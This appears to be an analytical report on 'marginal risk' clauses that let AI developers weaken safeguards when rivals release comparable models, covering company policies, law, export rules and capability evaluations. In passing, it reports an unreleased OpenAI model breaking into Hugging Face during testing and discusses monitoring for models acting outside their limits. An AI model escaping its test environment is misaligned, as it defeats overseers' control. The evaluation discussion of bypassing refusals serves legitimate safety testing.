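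Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, safeguards passed if realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe relative to "other available tools". That phrase has no date, so if the tools include open-weight models, the same leaked answer adds less as those models improve. Anthropic could then have passed its own test with weaker safeguards, without relying on its separate clause about competitors.

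OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks has a similar ambiguity. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Once criminals have another model that removes them, someone could argue that the bottlenecks no longer exist. This argument doesn't apply to the biological threshold because its baseline is tied to a specific year.

### Anthropic's footnote of 2025

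The competitor clause, a footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, applies if another frontier developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

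Under the footnote, Anthropic could conclude from the rival's conduct alone that the added risk was small. It did not have to show that the rival's model was as good at the dangerous task, or that people blocked by Anthropic's safeguards would switch to that model. The argument depends on both of those premises as well as on the rival neglecting its own safeguards.

The words "about to" also allow a company to drop a safeguard before a rival's model is available. Suppose a company drops its screening in March because a rival will release an unprotected model in June. For three months, users the screening would have blocked have nothing to switch to. On the figures from the earlier worked example, the screening would avert eight successful attacks per 1,000 attempts during that time, but the company would be reasoning as if it averted 3.8 or fewer.

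The footnote also did not limit how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards. Anthropic did not promise to keep them above the rival's level or to restore them if the rival improved its own.

The procedure for lowering safeguards was more demanding than the standard of evidence. The footnote is attached to the rule on changing the policy, which suggests that Anthropic would have lowered its safeguards by amending it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic also promised to publish amendments before they took effect, so outsiders would at least have known about the change.

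### Anthropic's rules of 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The footnote is gone, but the reasoning behind it is now in the introduction. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which careful developers pause while others carry on without strong protections, so the least careful set the pace and the careful lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

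The introduction also says that the previous policy aimed for acceptable absolute risk regardless of what other developers did. That is true of the policy's main commitments, but the footnote already contained an exception.

Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations by itself. How much competitors matter therefore depends on the danger.

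For known biological and chemical weapons, a category that includes the virus case, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its present protections. These include access controls, payments for reports of ways to bypass the safeguards, and classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen requests and answers. The details may change, but the measures must remain at least as robust. The policy makes no exception for careless rivals, so Anthropic could not switch off its screening even if another company published an equally capable open-weight model. On this point the 2026 policy is stricter than the footnote it replaced.

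The rules are looser for models that could automate AI research, which Anthropic calls "highly capable". An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It delays development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
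- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it matches or exceeds their overall protection, and delays until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it makes a significant effort to catch up but does not necessarily delay.

These commitments reverse the direction of the 2025 footnote, because a competitor's good conduct now raises what Anthropic must do. They do not expressly permit Anthropic to do less when a competitor behaves badly. However, the second commitment applies only if all competitors are careful, so one careless company is enough to remove the obligation to wait. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

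The 2026 policy regulates marginal-risk arguments most directly in its rules for Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on such an analysis to go ahead, it must also report:

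- how its capabilities and protections compare with those of relevant competitors,
- how the comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits come from keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier,
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

Anthropic must also assess the absolute risk that remains after its protections. It promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. This partly answers the worry that a series of small increases will hide a large total, because the report has to include the total.

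The word "unavoidably" is harder to interpret because the policy doesn't define when a risk counts as unavoidable if other companies could choose to reduce it. A competitor's model is unavoidable from Anthropic's point of view if Anthropic cannot stop it, but the competitor can say the same about Anthropic's model, as in the earlier example of three developers.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Trust. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must make the extra disclosures even if it relies on the marginal risk argument only "partly". When the argument plays a smaller role, the public therefore learns about it, but the two executives can still decide alone. The policy does not specify who determines whether a role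 is major.

Anthropic must obtain outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk, and the Trust can request a review at any time. A marginal-risk argument about biological weapons does not by itself require outside review.

### OpenAI's four conditions

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same capability area, subject to four conditions. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it opens a qualitatively new route.

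OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred, so an expected release is not enough. This is stricter than Anthropic's footnote. But the scenario includes a system that a rival has developed but not released, which an ordinary offender couldn't use instead. For a released closed model, OpenAI could test the capability but would struggle to determine how good its protections are. The framework doesn't describe what rigorous confirmation involves or who carries it out.

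**No meaningful rise in overall risk.** OpenAI must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Of the four conditions, this one comes closest to what matters, because it compares the risk if OpenAI keeps its safeguards with the risk if it weakens them. Making that comparison properly requires estimates of the substitution share, the quality gap and any gain from using two models together, none of which the framework mentions.

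It also sets no figure for a meaningful increase. In the earlier worked example, removing a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts raises successful attacks from 6.6 to 10 per 1,000 attempts. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so 3.4 more successes would be appalling. But if attempts are rare enough, a company might call the same change negligible. The section also doesn't require companies to assess successive adjustments together, so a company could make several that are each too small to count as meaningful.

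OpenAI must say publicly that it is making the adjustment. Outsiders could then object, and other developers would learn that the reference point had changed. This condition does not require OpenAI to publish its estimate of the effect on risk or to give notice before the change.

To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to validate that claim. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could undercut the other. If the careless rival improved its protections, OpenAI might have to strengthen its own again. Anthropic's footnote had no similar mechanism to prevent a permanent decline in protections.

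The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's accomplishes little when that developer has published an open-weight model, because capable users can remove the model's safeguards altogether. If OpenAI reduced the share of attempts its screening stops from 90% to 20%, it would still be more protective than a model that stops nobody, but the number of successes averted in the worked example would fall from 3.4 to about 0.8 per 1,000 attempts. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI applies that condition itself.

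The section covers more than misuse. OpenAI's framework also tracks AI's ability to improve itself and requires safeguards against misaligned models, which act harmfully on their own. As with accidents, a rival's weak protections against loss of control don't justify a company weakening its own. The framework does not treat these cases separately, so the outcome again depends on the assessment of overall risk.

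### A second way in for rivals' models

OpenAI can take competitors into account without using the marginal-risk section. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group must consider, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on a review of other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of their safeguards.

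If many dangerous models are already in use, the group could conclude that a modest safeguard is sufficient because the remaining risk is small compared with the baseline. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this judgement. A company that lowers an established requirement must announce it, but it may not have to announce a low requirement that it sets for a new model with its competitors in mind. The framework does not specify how the two provisions relate.

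At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's 2026 rule requires the board to approve any decision in which the marginal risk argument plays a major role, but the marginal risk section of OpenAI's policy has no similar requirement.

### Whether OpenAI has changed its conditions

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

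The newer document covers smaller disasters, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For biological weapons, it repeats the comparison with tools available in 2021. At the lowest level of risk, a model offers little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but OpenAI does not specify whether a downloadable model counts as publicly available. The document's rules on accepting risk do not mention relaxing safeguards because of a rival. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protections. These commitments would therefore still apply if OpenAI used the marginal-risk section of the older framework.

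OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company did so because one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing and because it had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that uses roughly 20% additional computing power and made it mandatory for its most capable training runs.

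A cost that large gives a company a strong motive to ask whether to keep a safeguard its rivals lack. But OpenAI's monitoring is largely meant to catch models that act outside their limits, so the availability of comparable models elsewhere is no reason to drop it.

OpenAI kept using the old framework while rewriting it. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level under that framework and said that it required stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, such as safety cases, and confirmed that the company had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026, so the four conditions of April 2025 remain the most recent public version.

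There is also no known case of a developer publicly lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses, so nobody outside the companies can say how they would interpret "small", "meaningfully" or "rigorously confirm". OpenAI's public decisions in late 2026 increased protection. The absence of announcements is weaker evidence about decisions on new models, because a company can consider its rivals in those decisions without saying so.

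### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Four other companies brought available alternatives into the policies they published in February 2025, each at a different point.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described certain mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only some developers used them. The company warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. It set no conditions comparable to OpenAI's on public acknowledgement or on remaining more careful than the least careful developer.

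Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* made the comparison part of the threshold. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the company had identified. Taken literally, this wording could let a rival's release change the classification of Meta's model, because Meta's model does not uniquely enable an attack that another available model already enables. The requirement for safeguards would then never arise, so Meta would have none to lower. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria for choosing which dangers to track, one of which is that the harm must be "net new". But OpenAI specifies a comparison with tools available without frontier AI, such as those of 2021, so a rival's frontier model cannot stop a harm from counting as net new.

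Microsoft was the most explicit about its baseline. When assessing a model, it considered the uplift over tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon's threshold for biological and other weapons referred to material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. A downloadable model could well count as such a tool, but Amazon did not say whether it does.

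In the virus case, the company's model and the downloadable one give about the same help, so the measured uplift depends on the baseline. It would be close to zero under Microsoft's approach, but under OpenAI's 2021 baseline it would be as large as if the downloadable model did not exist.

### California's exclusion

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with biological weapons.

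The definition excludes risks from information a model provides if the public can already get that information in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A textbook, scientific paper or website therefore counts as an available alternative, but another company's model does not, even if anyone can download it.

The company in the virus case could cite a published laboratory manual, but not the downloadable model, to argue that a particular answer falls outside the law. The California baseline is therefore close to a pre-AI baseline, except that it has no fixed date. If scientists publish a dangerous method next year, it becomes part of the baseline.

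The exclusion is also narrow because it covers only information. A chatbot can look at a novice's failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a manual can't do even if it contains every fact the chatbot provides. Whether such advice exists elsewhere "in substantially similar form" is debatable. An AI system that carries out a cyberattack by itself does more than supply information, so the exclusion probably wouldn't help its developer.

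The wording leaves a gap that could grow over time. If someone asks a model for dangerous instructions and posts the answer on an ordinary website, the public can read it without using a model. The website could then count as a source other than a foundation model, or the model could still count as the true source.

The law does not prescribe how strong safeguards must be. A developer can't use a rival's model to shorten the list of catastrophic risks that its framework must address, but the exclusion doesn't prevent it from considering rivals when it chooses how to respond to those risks. A clause like OpenAI's is therefore compatible with the law. The law also requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it does not.

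### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government took nearly the opposite approach in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one.

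Here a foundation model is the baseline. The rule's reasoning resembles the substitution argument, in that controlling a closed model's weights achieves nothing when a foreign buyer can download a better model. The rule was stricter than the company clauses in some respects, because only weights that a developer had already published could lift the control. A competitor's closed model did not count, and neither did a forecast that an open model would soon appear.

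The comparison of power was much cruder. A closed model may be weaker overall than the best open-weight model but better at designing viruses, if its developer trained it on biological data. A test of general power would allow its weights to be exported freely, even though no equivalent was available for the dangerous task. The same test could also restrict a stronger general model that is no better at anything harmful. OpenAI's marginal-risk section is more precise, since it limits any adjustment to the capability area in which the rival has crossed a threshold.

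Under the rule, a single developer could also have lifted the control on every weaker closed model at once by releasing one powerful open model. Because published models cannot be recalled, the baseline could only rise.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of the rule, that it would rescind it, so nobody learned how this would work. The rule concerned the export of model weights, and a state that obtains a closed model's weights can do far more with them than a user can do with a screened chatbot. The rule shows how a government defined availability, but it set no standard for safeguards on a model's answers.

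### Foreign availability

American export law had a test for the same argument long before modern AI. Exporters have often complained that a control only sends buyers to foreign suppliers, and the Export Administration Regulations let them make this claim formally through a procedure for determining "foreign availability". The government decides whether a comparable item is available in fact from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective.

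Under the test, an item is available in fact to a country if producers there make it or buyers there can obtain it from elsewhere. Comparable quality covers an item's function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance, lifespan and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control. A quantity is sufficient if it would defeat that purpose. For a country targeted for security reasons, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant.

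An exporter who claims foreign availability has to support the claim with evidence, such as product specifications or production records, but the Commerce Department decides. In 2015 it found foreign availability in China for a type of machine that etches computer chips, because a Chinese manufacturer was producing comparable equipment in sufficient quantity, a standard that a prototype alone would not have met.

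In the virus case, the procedure would require more than any of the company clauses do. The test results on the downloadable model are only partial evidence of comparable quality, because a model that gives the same answers may still be harder to set up or keep running, which corresponds to the maintenance of a machine. Availability in fact would depend on whether the people whom the screening blocks can obtain and operate the model. Williams and colleagues' conditions, such as awareness of the rival model and ease of switching, concern the same thing.

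The export test's quantity criterion has to be adapted for AI models, because anyone can copy a model file without limit, while the computing power and skill needed to run it are scarcer. If only a few well-equipped teams can run the alternative, it is available in sufficient quantity for them but not for the thousands of people who use an ordinary chat assistant. A developer following the test would have to specify which of these groups its safeguard is meant to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both define dangerous capability by the kind of person the model helps, such as a novice with basic technical training, but neither company's competitor clause addresses whether the same novice could use the rival's model.

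The clauses also let an AI developer judge its own claim, whereas under the export procedure, an exporter with a financial interest in showing that a control is useless must convince a government department that does not share this interest. Anthropic requires approval by its board and the Trust, which partly separates the people who make the argument from those who accept it, though all of them have responsibilities to the same company.

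A finding of foreign availability doesn't automatically end a control. The President can keep it in place if removing it would harm national security, and the government then tries to negotiate an end to the foreign supply with the countries it comes from. AI companies cannot negotiate on behalf of a state, and agreements with competitors may raise legal problems. The nearest equivalent in the company policies is Anthropic's promises to press for regulation. However, an export control stays in force during negotiations, while the 2025 footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards while it was still lobbying.

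## Testing a model against those already available

Before a developer cites a rival's model as a reason to drop a safeguard, it has to estimate how well its own model, without safeguards, does the dangerous task compared with the best alternative. Evaluators can't stage real attacks, so they give both models the same tests of dangerous skills, or of harmless skills that resemble them, and compare the scores.

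Safeguards can distort this comparison because an evaluator may mistake refusal for inability. Suppose the company in the virus case gives its assistant and the downloadable model the same 100 laboratory questions. The assistant refuses 50 and answers 40 of the others correctly, while the downloadable model refuses none and answers 60 correctly. The downloadable model appears to lead by 20 points, but if the assistant would answer 80 correctly with the screening off, the assistant is the better model by 20 points. Evaluators avoid this error by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse, or by getting round the refusals in another way.

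Scores also depend on tools and effort. A model that can search the web and retry may outscore a better model that gets one attempt without tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. A company that elicits its own model badly can make a rival's model look equal, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone. If it tests its own model more thoroughly than the rival's, the gap will look larger than it is, so a small measured gap is stronger evidence that the models are comparable.

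### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe first retraining it to be as dangerous as they could make it. They removed its refusals and tried to improve its performance in biology and cybersecurity. They had in mind a technically skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could modify such a model but couldn't build one.

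The testers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests they used a helpful-only version of o3. The open models refused some questions, so the testers bypassed the refusals and sampled repeatedly until they got answers. On questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts.

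SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. The biology results for the retrained model were:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological attacks | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
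| Failed experiments from unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The test on unpublished procedures gave the result least favourable to release. Scientists based the questions on procedures they had used that were not online, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Even before retraining, gpt-oss scored higher than the open models it was compared with. But every model scored below 36.4%, the threshold OpenAI had set from the scores of 12 expert scientists.

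OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated before release. The first, about absolute ability, was whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both.

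At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained model generally outperformed in SecureBio's assessment. While OpenAI was still testing, other developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and in OpenAI's follow-up tests, they were competitive with the retrained model. If OpenAI had finished before those releases, the marginal risk of the same model would have looked larger.

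OpenAI also found that no single open model consistently outperformed the others. On most tests, some open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss, but it was not always the same model. Someone trying to match gpt-oss on every task might need several models and would have to know which to use at each step. Comparing gpt-oss with the best open score on each test doesn't account for this difficulty.

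Wallace and colleagues put more effort into drawing out the capabilities of gpt-oss than those of its open rivals, which mostly made the comparison more cautious. They retrained gpt-oss but none of the rivals, and in OpenAI's own tests only the retrained model could search the web. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do at worst. The marginal risk of gpt-oss in biology may therefore have been smaller than it appears from the scores, although this also means that the models already available were more dangerous than they looked.

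The comparison with o3 is different because the public could use o3 only with its safeguards in place. The helpful-only version represented what an attacker might obtain by evading those safeguards or by splitting a harmful question into innocent parts. If evasion is difficult, the helpful-only version is not an available alternative, and a model's lower score is weak evidence of low marginal risk. The lower score is better evidence about the model's absolute ability, since OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level.

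For cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not establish whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than other open models. The tests included "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The retrained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Extra training helped little, largely because the model failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. The cybersecurity case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on its low absolute ability.

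OpenAI also tested a safeguard that remains after a model is downloaded. It had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. The two models then performed about equally in biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect on this measure. Other researchers have had more success with filtering, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the details of the method matter.

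The study supports a limited claim about biology in August 2025. OpenAI had a stake in the result, but it paid for an unusually demanding test of its own model and let outsiders criticise the method. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

### GLM-5.2 and its closed rivals

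Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested it against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the two closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses.

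The refusal rate of zero supports the premise that the alternative has weaker protection. It also means an ordinary user doesn't need to find a modified copy of GLM-5.2 before asking for help with such tasks. But a model that accepts every request may still give poor answers, and a developer needs to know how much worse they are than its own model's before it can judge what its refusals achieve.

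Models sometimes improve a great deal in a few months, so a lag of "a few months" does not answer that question. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing. AISI and CAISI each found that GLM-5.2's closest match in cybersecurity was a model released before those jumps, so GLM-5.2 could be only months behind GPT-5.5 and still be much less successful.

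The closed model that GLM-5.2 matches also depends on who tests it and on what:

| Tester | Type of test | Performance of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, the developer | Standard coding tests | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| CAISI | Its own software-engineering test | Significantly below Claude Opus 4.6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity tests | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AISI | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
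| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 |

Z.AI and CAISI disagree most about software engineering. CAISI created its own test and describes it as uncontaminated, meaning that the tasks were not in the models' training data. Tasks from public tests may be in that data, and developers can also train their models on similar problems. A company that relied on Z.AI's figure could conclude that an alternative had caught up with Claude Opus 4.7 when it still performed worse than an older model on unfamiliar work. Z.AI has a reason to report high scores, and a rival that wanted an excuse to drop its safeguards would have little reason to question them.

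Even one developer's figures can support opposite conclusions about whether its model has caught up. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.AI's results for its next model, GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up therefore depends on which of these abilities the safeguard is meant to withhold. Z.AI was also planning to limit access to selected security partners, and if offenders can't obtain a model, it isn't an alternative for them, however well it scores.

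Measurement errors have worse consequences when the model being tested is itself open-weight. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, recommend that evaluators act at lower levels of measured ability for such models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add access controls after release.

### AISLE and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a project to use it to repair important software. It made the model available only to a limited group. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and built sophisticated attacks on some of them. If small downloadable models could do the same, restricting Mythos Preview would protect very little.

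Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, soon argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already widely available. He took vulnerabilities from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Anthropic had presented a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD as a leading example, and all eight models found it. One of them, the smaller version of gpt-oss, cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge.

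The models' results differed on a subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The larger gpt-oss recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. The other six did worse, and one labeled the code secure. Fort concluded that cyber ability is "jagged", meaning a model may excel at one task and fail a similar one. Fort also concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself.

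AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because its system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities would be harder to sell if customers thought they needed access to Mythos Preview. The company does have a substantial record, with more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 software projects. But Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the system combines proprietary models with specially trained open ones, so this record does not show how well experts would do with open models alone.

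The main objection is that isolating the code removes much of the task. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the claim, one commenter contrasts searching a million lines for a bug with being given the few lines that contain it. Fort also told the models where the FreeBSD function got its data and sometimes gave hints about what to consider. He acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replies that a well-designed system would select suspicious code and supply such context automatically, as he says both AISLE's and Anthropic's systems do.

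That reply makes the experiment relevant to people who can build such a system, but it doesn't establish that an automated search using only small models would have selected these functions. Fort also didn't give Mythos Preview and the small models the same task. He compared the small models' answers about preselected code with what Anthropic said its model had achieved by searching whole programs. A direct test would run each model in the same system on the same unexamined software, with the same budget, and count confirmed vulnerabilities and false alarms.

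False alarms were a serious problem. After a reader raised the issue, Fort showed the models a version of the FreeBSD code with the flaw repaired. Six models each examined the broken version three times and the repaired version three times. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the broken code, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only the larger gpt-oss was right every time, and it had failed a different, supposedly trivial false-alarm test.

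False alarms matter a great deal in a large search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which ten are vulnerable, and a model flags all ten along with two-thirds of the 9,990 safe ones. Only one in 667 of its 6,670 alarms is real. If the model flagged 1% of the safe functions instead, about one alarm in 11 would be real. The error rate may be lower on ordinary functions than on repaired code, which is especially hard to judge because it closely resembles broken code. A system can also check alarms by running the program to see whether it crashes, as Fort says Anthropic's does. But only someone who can provide this checking can use a small model that needs it as a substitute.

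Fort also told the models which of the system's defences were missing and asked how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned fluently, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get past a tight limit on the size of the attack. Several proposed other methods, which Fort did not test. He suggests that Mythos Preview's real lead was in this kind of inventive engineering, and adds that defenders need it less often than reliable detection. Attackers do need working exploits, so Fort's results are more reassuring about defenders' access to good tools than about misuse.

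### Independent tests of Kimi models

Moonshot AI's Kimi models provide a further check because government evaluators, who have no product to sell, have tested them. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, improved only modestly on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1 and lagged behind leading US models. Kimi K3 provides the more informative comparison. Moonshot released it in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month.

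UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with closed US models whose system-level safeguards the evaluators had switched off. The difference between what Kimi K3 offered and what those models could do unprotected is close to the quality gap a developer needs to measure. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

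| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. It gives credit for partial progress, and the most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 attempts, while the most capable models, which are from the US, did so in 20 of 41 (49%) on average. Zero successes in 41 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so Kimi K3 might occasionally succeed, but a rate near 49% is practically ruled out.

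The network attack takes place on a simulated company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The two most capable closed models that evaluators had tested earlier completed it in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3 looks more than half as good as those two models when judged by progress through the attack, but only about a sixth as good when judged by completed attacks. Completed attacks are the better measure of the gap for an attacker who gains nothing until the end.

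These results contradict any general claim that open models had caught up with closed ones in cybersecurity by July 2026. They do not refute Fort's experiment, because ExploitBench starts from a known vulnerability and his main claim was about finding vulnerabilities. UK AISI and CAISI also call the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

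### What equal scores leave open

Two models may get the same score because the test is too easy or too hard to tell them apart. All eight models Fort tested found the FreeBSD flaw, and no model completed OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025. Small tests can also hide differences by chance, and Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their margins of error are several points wide. Evaluators who want to claim that two models are equivalent should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data exclude a difference that large.

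The difference that matters may be tiny. In the earlier worked example, the two models' success rates were 1.0% and 0.8%. An evaluator would need about 35,000 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. No one could run that many realistic attempts, so evaluators use easier tasks and have to assume that scores on those tasks track the chance of serious harm.

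Short tests can also hide differences in reliability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a failure at any step ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the attack in 72% of attempts, and one that succeeds 93% of the time completes it in 10%. Real models can sometimes recover from mistakes, so the calculation exaggerates the effect. It still shows how a small difference on separate steps could lead to a difference on the whole attack as large as the one between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models.

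Unreliability matters less when the attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level cybersecurity puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching published code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The network Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise actions that would trigger an alarm. Two models that do equally well there could therefore perform differently on a real company's network, where a clumsy attacker may get only one chance.

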